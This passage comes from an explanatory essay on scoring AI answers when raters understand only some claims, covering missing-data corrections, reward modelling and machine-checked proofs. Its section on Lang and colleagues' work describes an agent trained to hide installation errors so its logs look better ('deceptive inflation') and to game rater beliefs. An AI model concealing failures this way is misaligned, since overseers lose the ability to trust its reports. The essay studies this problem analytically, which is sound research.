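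The design treats human ratings as the gold standard, and Kim acknowledges that it doesn't deal with unreliable raters. Specialists in the second stage can catch claims that sound right but are false. Lay raters will be unable to judge some of the sampled claims, so the original problem returns. They may also guess that a fluent claim is true, and a model judge trained on similar people's verdicts may predict the same. The correlation between human and model ratings would then be high, and the formula would give a smaller number of human reviews for material that both misjudge.

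Imputing ratings with such a judge and no second stage copies the bias. A judge that learned from the understood claims in answer A, and had no sign that the others were different, would predict that 96% of the unrated claims were true. The completed dataset would have a score of 0.96 and no visible gaps. High agreement with raters on the claims they judged would not rule out this bias, because the errors are in the unrated claims.

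### Modelling the tendency to skip

When judgements are missing not at random (MNAR), an analyst can try to model the skipping itself. Educational testers do this for exam questions that students leave blank. They jointly estimate two hidden traits for each student, ability and a tendency to omit answers.

Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, tested this model on simulated exams that 3,000 people took, with 32 questions and about 30% of answers missing. They varied the reason for the gaps and compared the model with two simpler treatments. The entries are errors in estimated average ability, on a scale where the standard deviation of ability is 1:

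| Treatment of omitted answers | Omitted at random | Omitted because of a general tendency | Only wrong answers omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | −0.74 | −0.93 | 0.00 |
| Ignored | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Tendency to omit modelled | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

The model works when people differ in how readily they skip, but it barely helps when skipping depends on whether the answer would be wrong. Counting blanks as wrong is exactly right in that case, but it produces large errors in the others.

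The model's estimates implied a strong link between low ability and omission, which showed that the omissions weren't random. But they couldn't show whether wrong answers or a general tendency to omit caused the gaps. The results of the three treatments differed by nearly the same amounts in either case, and the model's fit gave little sign of a problem.

The same probably applies to claims as to exam answers. A rater's overall skip rate indicates how cautious or knowledgeable the rater is, but not whether the claims they skipped are false more often than the ones they judged.

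### Heckman's model and a random glossary

Economists often use a selection model from James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). It has two equations. An outcome y equals f(x) + ε, where x stands for recorded features and ε for everything else that affects the outcome. The outcome is observed only if g + u is above zero, where g depends on recorded features and u covers the unrecorded reasons for being observed. If ε and u have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then among observed cases

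average of y = f(x) + ρσ × λ(g)

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, and λ(g) is the height of the standard normal curve at g divided by the area to its left. The last term is the selection bias. Its factor λ is about 0.20 for a case with a 90% chance of being observed, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%.

The analyst first fits a model that predicts whether each case is observed and uses it to estimate λ for each one. The analyst then fits a regression to the observed cases, with λ as an extra variable. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and leaving the λ term out of the predictions removes the bias.

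This works reliably only with an instrument, a variable that affects whether a case is observed but does not affect the outcome. Without one, λ is just another function of x, and the regression can separate it from f(x) only by its exact shape, which comes from the assumed normal distribution.

For ratings, the instrument has to change comprehension without changing truth. A randomly assigned glossary could do this. Suppose two similar groups of raters read answers like A, and only one group gets definitions of the technical terms:

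| Group | Claims understood | True among these | Both understood and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glossary | 50% | 96% | 0.480 |
| Glossary | 70% | 88% | 0.616 |

The glossary makes another 20% of claims understandable, and these account for the extra 0.136 in the last column. Their true share is therefore

(0.616 − 0.480) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.68

The raters without a glossary skipped these claims, which are true much less often than the ones they judged. This is direct evidence, from lay verdicts alone, that the skipping was selective.

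The calculation assumes that the glossary makes no claim harder to understand. If it confused raters about 5% of claims that they would otherwise have followed, it must have made 25% newly understandable, because the net gain was 20%. Most of the lost claims would be true, since only 2% of all claims were both understood and false without the glossary. Between 66% and 74% of the newly understood claims would then be true, so a small violation of the assumption doesn't change the conclusion. The calculation also assumes that the glossary doesn't change raters' verdicts on claims they already understood. Official-looking definitions might make the whole answer seem more trustworthy. Raters would then accept more false claims, and the 68% would be too high.

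The table has no data on the truth of the 30% of claims that raters couldn't follow even with the glossary. Without further assumptions, the overall share of true claims could be anywhere from 0.616 to 0.916, compared with a worst-case range of 0.48 to 0.98 before the glossary. A model can produce a single figure, but that figure depends heavily on the model chosen. A version of Heckman's model for yes-or-no outcomes estimates that about 21% of the remaining claims are true, which makes the overall share 0.68. A linear model, in which the share of true claims falls steadily as claims get harder, estimates 48% and an overall share of 0.76, although it also implies a probability above 1 for the easiest claims. Both models reproduce the table exactly. The actual share in answer A is 0.78.

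Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared Heckman's method with weighting on artificial data, where the truth was known. In the hardest setting, the unrecorded causes of selection had a correlation of 0.9 with the unrecorded part of the outcome. Howe trained small neural networks on the selected cases and measured how often their 90% prediction intervals contained new values, in regions where selection was rare:

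| Method | With an instrument | Without an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Weighting with the exact selection probabilities | 43.1% | Not reported |
| Heckman, two steps | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | 89.1% | 84.7% |

Weighting did worse than no correction, even when the selection probabilities were known exactly. It gave the most weight to cases that were selected despite a low probability of selection, and those tended to have unusually high outcomes. In ratings, such a case would be an obscure claim that a rater happened to understand, perhaps because it was correct and clearly stated. Counting its rating ten times would make the other obscure claims look better than they are.

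The 84.7% in the last row is misleading. Without an instrument, the networks' predictions differed so much that their intervals were wide enough to contain most values, but the predictions were still off by an average of 0.58, more than the standard deviation of the noise (0.5). With an instrument, the two-step method's average error was 0.002. All the methods did well when selection depended only on recorded features.

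Howe generated data that followed Heckman's assumptions, the most favorable conditions for the method. The paper also tried the method on real house prices and wine ratings, removing cases by a known rule. The two-step version had better-calibrated intervals than any other method that didn't see the removed data, but the researcher had built in an instrument for these tests too. The paper's public tables of AI benchmark scores had no instrument, and researchers choose which of those scores to report. On these tables, 8 of 13 fits ended with an estimated correlation of exactly 1 or −1, a standard sign that the model can't be trusted.

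### When silence is not a negative vote

Chatbot companies can also learn from what users do unprompted, such as copying a reply. A user who doesn't copy a reply may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, a method that allows for both possibilities.

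It gives each reply two probabilities, p that the user likes it and t that the user is inclined to act on what they like. A copy happens only if both are the case. After silence, the chance that the user liked the reply is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose a user has an 80% chance of liking a reply (p = 0.8). If users copy 90% of the factual answers they like (t = 0.9), silence lowers that chance to 29%. In casual conversation, where users copy only 10% of the replies they like (t = 0.1), silence lowers it only to 78%. ImplicitRM estimates both p and t and trains the reward model on the resulting mixture, so silence after casual conversation counts only slightly against a reply.

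The researchers tested this on three preference datasets by hiding labels and simulating which users would act. They measured how much of the variation in the true labels the reward model explained:

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

The gain over counting silence as dislike was largest when few satisfied users acted. On UltraFeedback, the gain fell from about 65 percentage points when 10% of satisfied users acted to about 10 points when 90% did.

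The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct, but copies alone can't establish them. If 40% of users copy a reply, 80% might like it and half of those copy it, or 40% might like it and all of those copy it. The data contain only the product of these two rates, so separating them requires assumptions about how liking and acting vary from reply to reply.

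Unrated claims pose a similar problem, because the rater who skipped a claim might have accepted or rejected it. A developer who counts every unrated claim as false makes the same mistake as one who counts every user's silence as dislike. But Wang and colleagues set out to recover what users like, so even a perfect version of their method would reward false pharmacology if it were fluent and users liked and copied it.

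### Shadow variables

An instrument is related to whether raters understand a claim but not to whether the claim is true. A shadow variable is recorded for every claim and is related to whether the claim is true, but among true claims, and separately among false ones, it is unrelated to whether raters understand the claim.

An automatic citation check might qualify. Suppose that among the understood claims in many answers like A, 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones pass it. If the same rates hold for unrated claims, and 66% of those pass, their true share s must satisfy

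0.90 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s) = 0.66

which gives s = 0.60 and an overall share of 0.78, the correct figure. The method allows skipping to depend on truth itself, which weighting and imputation do not.

The method fails if the check passes false claims more often when they are obscure. If half of the false unrated claims passed, the overall pass rate among unrated claims would be 74%. The analyst, still assuming that 30% of false claims pass, would conclude that 73% of the unrated claims were true and put the overall share at 0.85. The 30% is also hard to estimate, because only 2 of the 50 understood claims in A are false. A second language model would be a doubtful shadow variable because, like a judge used for imputation, it may fail on the same claims as people.

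### Tipping points

Without an instrument or a shadow variable, an analyst can still ask how wrong the MAR assumption would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose A competes with a rival answer known to be 90% true. Half of A's claims were understood, and 96% of those were true. If a share s of the unrated claims is true, A wins only if

0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × s > 0.90

which requires s to be above 0.84. This is the tipping point. Under MAR s would be 0.96, so A's lead disappears if unrated claims are true 12 percentage points less often than understood ones.

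Judging whether 0.84 is plausible requires outside knowledge, such as the results of the glossary experiment. In that experiment, 68% of the easiest skipped claims, which made up 20% of all claims, were true. For A to win, about 95% of the remaining, harder 30% would have to be true, which is hard to believe. Without such an experiment, an analyst might look at similar claims that somebody has investigated. For example, annotators followed up the claims that FactBench's automatic checker couldn't decide and found 57% of them true, far below 84%, although the claims that software can't decide may differ from those a lay rater can't.

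For doubtful cases, the textbook section *Ignorable or nonignorable?* recommends starting from MAR and then looking for additional data that predict which values are missing. If doubts remain, it recommends simulating how extreme the departure from MAR must be to matter, and finally adjusting the imputed values in the suspected direction by varying amounts. Zeng and colleagues suggest a related measure, the robustness value, which is how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn a result. Analysts can compare it with the strength of factors they did record, such as topic.

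A tipping point is most useful when it is extreme. If it had been 0.30, the analyst could have declared A the winner without knowing much about pharmacology. When the tipping point is close to what experts consider likely, somebody has to check the claims.

### Checking a random sample of unrated claims

Hansen and Hurwitz (1946), in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, proposed interviewing in person a sample of the people who don't return a postal questionnaire. They worked out how many questionnaires and interviews would achieve a required precision at the lowest cost. According to NORC, an American survey research organisation, the US Census Bureau designed its American Community Survey this way. The Bureau posts questionnaires in the first month, in the second telephones households that haven't replied, and in the third visits a sample of those that still haven't.

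For ratings, the follow-up interview is an expert's verdict. Suppose lay raters have read thousands of claims from answers like A, understanding half and finding 96% of those true. An expert checks 50 of the unrated claims, picked at random, and finds 30 true. The estimated true share is

0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.78

The standard error is 0.50 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.035, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.85. That rules out the rated-only score of 0.96 and also rules out this response beating its rival, which is 90% true. Checking only 20 claims and finding 12 true would have been enough to show that the rival is more accurate. The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling the unrated claims, which is nearly all the uncertainty if the lay verdicts are correct and numerous.

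A follow-up sample is the only correction for gaps that raters create that doesn't need a model of why they skipped claims. Whether they skipped long claims, false claims or every third claim, a random sample of the skipped claims will still represent all of them. Kim's design is valid for the same reason, and the two methods combine well. A language model could score all the unrated claims, and its predictions would reduce the number that an expert has to check.

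The sample has to be random, however, because an expert who chooses which claims to check may pick suspicious ones or those in their own specialty. The expert also has to give a verdict on every claim in the sample. Suppose they can't judge 5 of the 50 and find 27 of the other 45 true. The true share in the sample is then between 54% and 64%, and the overall estimate is between 0.75 and 0.80. That range is far narrower than the original 0.48 to 0.98, because the expert leaves only a tenth of the unrated half unresolved.

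The best size for the follow-up sample depends on what each verdict costs. Write V for the variance of truth among all claims, V₀ for its variance among unrated claims, W for the share unrated, and c and C for the cost of putting one claim to a lay rater and to an expert. The cheapest way to reach a given precision is to check a share of the unrated claims equal to

√( V₀ / (V − W × V₀) × c / C )

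For claims like A's, V is 0.17, V₀ is 0.24 and W is 0.50. The expert should check about 22% of the unrated claims if an expert check costs 100 times as much as a lay reading, and 43% if it costs 25 times as much. These shares are large because most of the uncertainty about A comes from its unrated claims.

Follow-up sampling corrects an average. It shows that about 40% of A's unrated claims are false, but not which ones, apart from the few the expert checked. To correct preference data, a developer would need separate samples for different kinds of answer, so that technical answers with many hidden errors lose credit and accurate ones don't.

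### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, software can check the correctness of text that no rater reads. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the exported proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

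People still had to understand what the code proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already vetted, in Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Because of the checkers, nobody had to follow the 17 million lines, but no checker could verify that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

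This remaining step can go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

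In practice, a more common problem may be code that correctly proves something other than the paper's main theorem. Xena looked at 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 and found about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is one of the paper's corollaries. A rater who saw only that the code passed would probably count the main claim as verified.

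Even a correct theorem statement can be long. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author knew of nobody who had carefully checked the hardest of them. Someone judging a machine-checked proof therefore still has to deal with unrated claims, in the definitions instead of the argument. Answer A's claims about blood-pressure tablets have no such proofs, so an expert would still have to check them.

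## What comparisons reveal when the evaluator's understanding is incomplete

Someone who knew how raters fill in what they don't understand might be able to infer what they value from their choices between whole answers, even without a record of which claims they skipped. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* how much can be inferred this way when a rater sees only part of what an AI system did. Lang and Forré (2025) extended the analysis in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* to raters who see everything but can't judge all of it.

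### Beliefs about what happened

In the 2024 paper's main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point to the user. The agent can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the user minds the concealment.

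The rater sees only the log. If it shows just the driver, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the errors. Suppose r = 1 and the rater considers the two equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the rater values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

Lang and colleagues collect such beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible sequence of events. Each entry is the probability the rater gives to that sequence after seeing that log. Multiplying B by G, the list of each sequence's total value (its return), gives the value the rater assigns to each log. These values replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, where their difference is multiplied by β, which measures how reliably the rater picks the log that seems better. The model allows the beliefs to be wrong or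 irrational, but it assumes that the rater averages over them correctly and has one fixed set of values. Real people don't behave this neatly, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

### Training on appearances

Standard RLHF ignores B and treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything. It inverts the formula to turn each choice probability into a difference in value. With unlimited data, the learned return of a sequence then equals the apparent value of its log plus a constant, so the trained agent maximises how good its behaviour looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where each sequence always produces the same log. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

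The table applies the result to two versions of the CUDA task. In the first, the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees only the driver in the log assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure. In the second, the installation works 10% of the time, and that probability is 90%.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average, version 1 | Apparent average, version 1 | True average, version 2 | Apparent average, version 2 |
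|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In version 1, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors, but hiding them looks better to the rater. In version 2, it should stop, but a suspicious rater would take silence for a hidden failure, so trying an installation that will probably fail, with the errors visible, looks better. A visible failure lowers the score by 5 points, while a hidden one appears to lower it by only the rater's suspicion times (5 + r). When CUDA is worth trying, hiding errors therefore looks better to the rater if suspicion is below 5 / (5 + r), which is 83% here. In simulations of this task with a 50% chance of success, the trained agent's behaviour switched at exactly the threshold the formula gives.

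Lang and colleagues call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They define the overestimation error of a sequence as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent value. A policy is a rule for how the agent acts, and compared with some reference policy it shows

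- deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better
- overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and it is truly worse.

Hiding errors in version 1 raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. Trying CUDA openly in version 2 lowers the average underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but loses 3.5 points. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Informing the rater is usually good, and it becomes overjustification only when the loss outweighs the benefit. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

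At least one of the two must occur if standard training picks a policy that isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. For any policy,

apparent average − true average = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so the difference between its apparent and true quality (apparent minus true) is larger than the best policy's. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must produce more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

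Both failures can occur with the three 100-claim answers used earlier to show how skipped claims distort a score, if the return is the share of claims that are true. A rater who leaves unrated claims out of the score gives A 0.96 and B 0.90, although their true shares are 0.78 and 0.90. A model that switches from B to A scores higher and raises the overestimation error from 0 to 0.18, which is deceptive inflation. A rater who counts unrated claims as half true gives B 0.86 and C only 0.70, although every claim in C is true. Switching from C to B lowers the underestimation error from 0.30 to 0.04, but it also lowers the true share from 1.00 to 0.90. This is overjustification, because the model gives up correct technical material for material that the rater can follow.

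Raters can't always prevent this by choosing differently. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, no pattern of choices leads standard training to the best outcome. That outcome looks the same as a mediocre one, and aiming for it carries a small risk of a bad outcome that looks different. If the rater prefers the shared appearance, the agent aims for the mediocre outcome, which always produces that appearance. If the rater prefers the other appearance, the agent aims for the bad outcome.

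The mismatch disappears if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. A rater who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and hides its failures would recognise a log showing only the driver as a failure. The apparent average of hiding errors in version 1 would then fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3.0. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The agent's behaviour also changes throughout training, so the rater would have to keep updating that knowledge.

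### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Suppose the learning system knows B. It can then look for returns that would make a rater with those beliefs choose as this one did. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 shows that, even with unlimited comparisons, the returns that fit are exactly those of the form

G + G′ + c

where G is the true return. The constant c is harmless because it adds the same amount to every option. G′ can be any change to the returns that meets two conditions. It must average to zero in every row of B, so that no log changes value in the rater's eyes. (Mathematicians call the set of such changes the kernel of B.) It must also be achievable, meaning that it is a sum of rewards for the individual states the agent passes through. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity. No learning algorithm can reduce it without further assumptions.

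The CUDA task has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, because there were no errors to show. Each kind of success is worth 11 points. If the rater considers them equally likely, returns of 1 for success with logging and 21 for success with discarded errors would produce exactly the same choices. A system that learned these returns instead would hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

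In a second task, the comparisons leave no ambiguity. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, so a silent log means either that the installation succeeded or that the agent didn't try it. The learning system can work out the value of stopping after Python from other sequences with unambiguous logs, and then solve for the value of a silent success. For example, if the rater gives each explanation a 50% probability and values the silent log 2.5 points above stopping after Python, a silent success must be worth 5 points more than stopping.

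Lang and colleagues compared standard training with a version that used the correct B:

| Task and rater | Truly best | Standard training | Training that models the rater's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Stop | Install, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% belief that silence means success | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
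| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% belief that silence means success | Install quietly | Install with a long log that the user dislikes | Install quietly |

Standard training found the best policy in none of the four cases, while modelling the rater's beliefs found it in three. The one failure came from the ambiguity over hidden errors. The second row had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck, so their theory explains only two of the three successes, the NumPy cases. The rater was simulated, and the learning system received the rater's exact choice probabilities and beliefs. The experiment confirms that the mathematics works in a small example, but it doesn't test whether anyone could specify a real person's beliefs well enough.

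Modelling the rater's beliefs can even make the outcome worse. Suppose an agent has three options. The first two look identical to the rater and are worth 1 each, and the third looks different and is worth 2. Standard training leads the agent to choose the third, because the apparent values happen to equal the true ones. A system that models a rater who considers the first two equally likely learns only that their average is 1. It could assign 5 to the first and −3 to the second, and choose the first. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest looking for methods that act cautiously when several returns fit the data.

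### Seeing everything and understanding part of it

A lay rater reading about blood-pressure tablets can see the whole answer. Lang and Forré cover this case by replacing sequences of events with features, which are properties of the AI's behaviour that matter to the rater. In their example, a rater can see every line of a proof but isn't competent to say whether it is correct. They also consider features more realistic, because nobody assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of events in a complex environment.

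Each piece of behaviour has true feature strengths, written λ, and strengths that the rater believes it has, written ε. The rater also gives each feature a weight, which is positive for features they like and negative for ones they dislike. Then

true value = sum of weight × true strength

rater's score = sum of weight × believed strength

The weights are the same in both lines, so given ε, a learning system can estimate them from the rater's scores and then apply them to λ to get true values.

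Lang and Forré illustrate this with someone rating blocks of code. The believed strengths below come from their example. To calculate the scores, suppose the rater's weights are −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
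| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 (truly 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block 5 has a vulnerability that the rater missed. If the rater scores only blocks 2 to 5, they never think they see a vulnerability, so the weight they give to vulnerabilities never affects a score. A weight of +5 would fit the data as well as −5, and a system that adopted +5 would write vulnerable code on purpose.

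Adding block 1, where the rater does notice the vulnerability, solves the problem. The rater believes block 1 differs from block 5 only in having the vulnerability and scores it 5 points lower, so the vulnerability's weight must be −5. A system that knows block 5 is also vulnerable can then correct the rater's score of 3 to a true value of −2, whereas standard training would keep the 3.

Lang and Forré call a model of the rater complete when it leaves no ambiguity about true values. They prove in Theorem 2.11 that the model is complete if every combination of true feature strengths that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believed they saw. If nothing is known about the weights in advance, the condition is also necessary. The rater can be wrong about particular items, as with block 5, as long as their beliefs vary in enough ways and the learning system has access to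 those beliefs.

Nobody has an exact list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré also prove a result that doesn't require one. The learning system can use a richer model than the true one, as long as the richer model can reproduce every pairing of true values and rater's scores that the true model allows. The richer model may leave more ambiguity about the true values, but if it leaves none, it gives the correct ones. They propose building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained AI model, and are encouraged by research that finds human-understandable concepts in such features. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper doesn't test it.

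### An answer with two parts

The same reasoning applies to the answer about blood-pressure tablets, with its four pieces of practical advice that the rater can follow and six claims about pharmacology that they can't. Consider different versions of that answer. Let u be the true share of the advice and v the true share of the pharmacology, and let the value of a version be

a × u + b × v

If every true claim is worth one point, a = 4 and b = 6. The rater can see u but has to fill in v with a belief, v̂. With β set to 1, the log-odds that the rater chooses one version over another are

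a × (difference in u) + b × (difference in v̂)

Two comparisons show what can be learned. In the first, both versions have the same tone, but one has a mistake in the advice, so u is 1 for one version and 0.75 for the other. In the second, both versions give the same advice, but one states the pharmacology confidently and the other hesitantly.

| How the rater fills in v | Chooses flawless advice over one mistake | Chooses confident pharmacology over hesitant | What the choices determine |
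|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is always the same | 73% | 50% | a |
| Assumes it equals u | 92% | 50% | a + b |
| Believes 0.9 if confident, 0.4 if hesitant | 73% | 95% | a and b |

The first rater's belief about the pharmacology never changes, so b never affects their choices. They would make the same choices whether they cared a great deal about correct pharmacology or didn't care at all.

The second rater shows a halo effect, so a mistake in the advice also lowers their opinion of the pharmacology. The mistake therefore lowers the response's score by 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 instead of 4 × 0.25 = 1. If a is the weight on the advice and b is the weight on the pharmacology, we can infer from this rater's choices only that a + b = 10. The values a = 4 and b = 6 fit those choices no better than a = 10 and b = 0. Even a = 12 and b = −2 would fit, although a negative b describes someone who prefers false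 pharmacology.

The third rater's belief varies separately from u. The first comparison gives a = 1 / 0.25 = 4, and the second gives b = 3 / 0.5 = 6. More generally, if each version is a point on a graph of v̂ against u, comparisons determine both weights whenever the points don't all lie on one straight line. Points on a known curve would be enough in theory, but the result would then depend on the curve's exact shape, much as Heckman's correction without an instrument depends on the assumed normal distribution.

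All of this assumes that the analyst knows how the rater fills in v. The 92% in the second row could also come from a rater of the first kind with a = 10. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that, without further assumptions, nobody can learn both how a person makes choices and what they value just from the choices. The analyst could estimate v̂ by asking raters to guess whether each obscure claim is true, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

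The rater might also enjoy confident prose. If a confident tone is worth c points by itself, the second comparison shows only that 0.5b + c = 3. Separating b from c would require changing the rater's belief in the pharmacology without making the answer more pleasant to read. A randomly assigned note saying that a doctor had checked the pharmacology might do this, since Shekar and colleagues found that people trusted the same medical answers more when told a doctor had given them. A second rater could also help if they have the same values as the first but their beliefs about the pharmacology vary differently.

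Errors in the assumed beliefs cause errors in the inferred weights. If the analyst thinks a confident tone raises v̂ by 0.4 when it really raises it by 0.5, they will infer that b is 7.5 instead of 6. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred return. But their bound becomes very loose when B is close to being ambiguous. Suppose a rater shows a strong halo effect and a confident tone adds only 0.05 to v̂. An analyst who assumes 0.10 would conclude that b = 3 and a = 7.

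Outside knowledge about the weights can make up for missing variation. An analyst who assumes that people value every true claim equally can infer that b is 1.5 times a. Either of the first two raters is then enough, since a = 4 implies b = 6, and a + b = 10 implies a = 4 and b = 6. Lang and Forré's framework allows for such restrictions. In one of their examples, a rater watches a robot hand from an angle that makes two mirror-image positions look the same. Building in the assumption that people value mirror images equally removes the ambiguity. The assumption about claims is less safe, because a false claim about how two drugs interact may do far more harm than a poor tip about mealtimes.

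### What people value and what is true

Suppose the method works perfectly, and the learning system finds that a = 4 and b = 6. It has then learned how much people want the pharmacology to be true. To score a new answer, it also needs v, the share of the pharmacology that is true. The comparisons contain no information about v because they depend on v̂, and tone determines the third rater's v̂.

If the system uses v̂ in place of v, the result is the same as standard training, where changing the tone from hesitant to confident adds 3 points, as much as making three more claims true. If it uses a typical value for v, such as 0.6, every answer gets the same credit for its pharmacology, so training does nothing to make the pharmacology more accurate.

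In Lang and Forré's equations, the rater's scores depend on the weights and on ε, the believed strengths. The true strengths, λ, enter only when the system later applies the weights. An error in λ therefore doesn't change the fit to the rater's scores, so collecting more scores would never expose it. In the code example, the system could correct the score of block 5 only because it already had information about the vulnerability. Lang and Forré point out that any rater can be described with a single feature called "goodness", but specifying λ would then require already knowing how good everything is.

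The true features have to come from somewhere else, and specialists could supply them for some answers. Lang and colleagues mention the related idea of combining a few expensive judgements by people who see everything with many cheap ones by people who don't. For answers that no specialist checks, the AI system may be the best source, since a model that writes about pharmacology may have learned which of its claims are true. Getting it to report this reliably is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in 2021.

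Such reports are hard to verify where they matter most. A feature that tracks truth and one that tracks what a rater would believe agree on every claim the rater judges correctly, so checking reports on those claims can't show which one the system uses. A reward model trained in the standard way would fit raters' choices better by using the feature that tracks their beliefs. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who could ask the AI about the relevant facts would come closer to having seen everything, and that this might remove the need to model the rater's beliefs. Researchers would instead have to understand the AI's beliefs and translate them into human concepts, which Lang and colleagues described in 2024 as an unsolved problem.

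## Pooling raters who understand different parts

A claim that one rater can't follow may be easy for another. A developer who has several raters judge each answer might therefore cover every claim that at least one of them understands. Whether this works depends on how the developer combines their judgements.

### Three fields and one vote

Suppose someone asks whether a workshop may pour a solvent down the drain. Two answers each make one claim about the law, one about chemistry and one about the statistics of water tests. Seventy percent of the raters understand only the legal claim, 20% only the chemistry and 10% only the statistics. Answer A is right only about the law, and answer B is right only about the chemistry and the statistics. Each rater chooses the answer that is right about the claim they understand.

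A wins by 70 to 30, although no rater made a mistake. More raters per comparison make this worse. A majority of three randomly chosen raters favours A 78% of the time, and a majority of five does so 84% of the time.

If the developer instead asks which answer wins in each field and gives the fields equal weight, B wins two to one. This is inverse weighting again, with each legal vote weighted by 1/0.7 and each statistical vote by 1/0.1. To do this, the developer needs a record of which raters understood which parts. Without it, the developer can't tell a 70–30 split caused by differences in understanding from one among raters who understood everything but had different tastes.

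Weighting every claim equally is also a choice. If a mistake about the law could lead to a prosecution and the other two mistakes are harmless, A may well be the better answer. But a claim's weight should depend on how much the claim matters, not on how many raters have studied the subject.

The method is also limited when few raters understand a part. In a pool of 100, the ten people who know statistics would decide a third of the result. If only one person knew statistics, that person would decide that third alone. And if both answers also made a claim about toxicology that nobody understood, there would be no votes on that claim to weight.

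### What a reward model learns from a mixed pool

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include raters' identities and the instructions they were following. The definition also covers which claims a rater understood.

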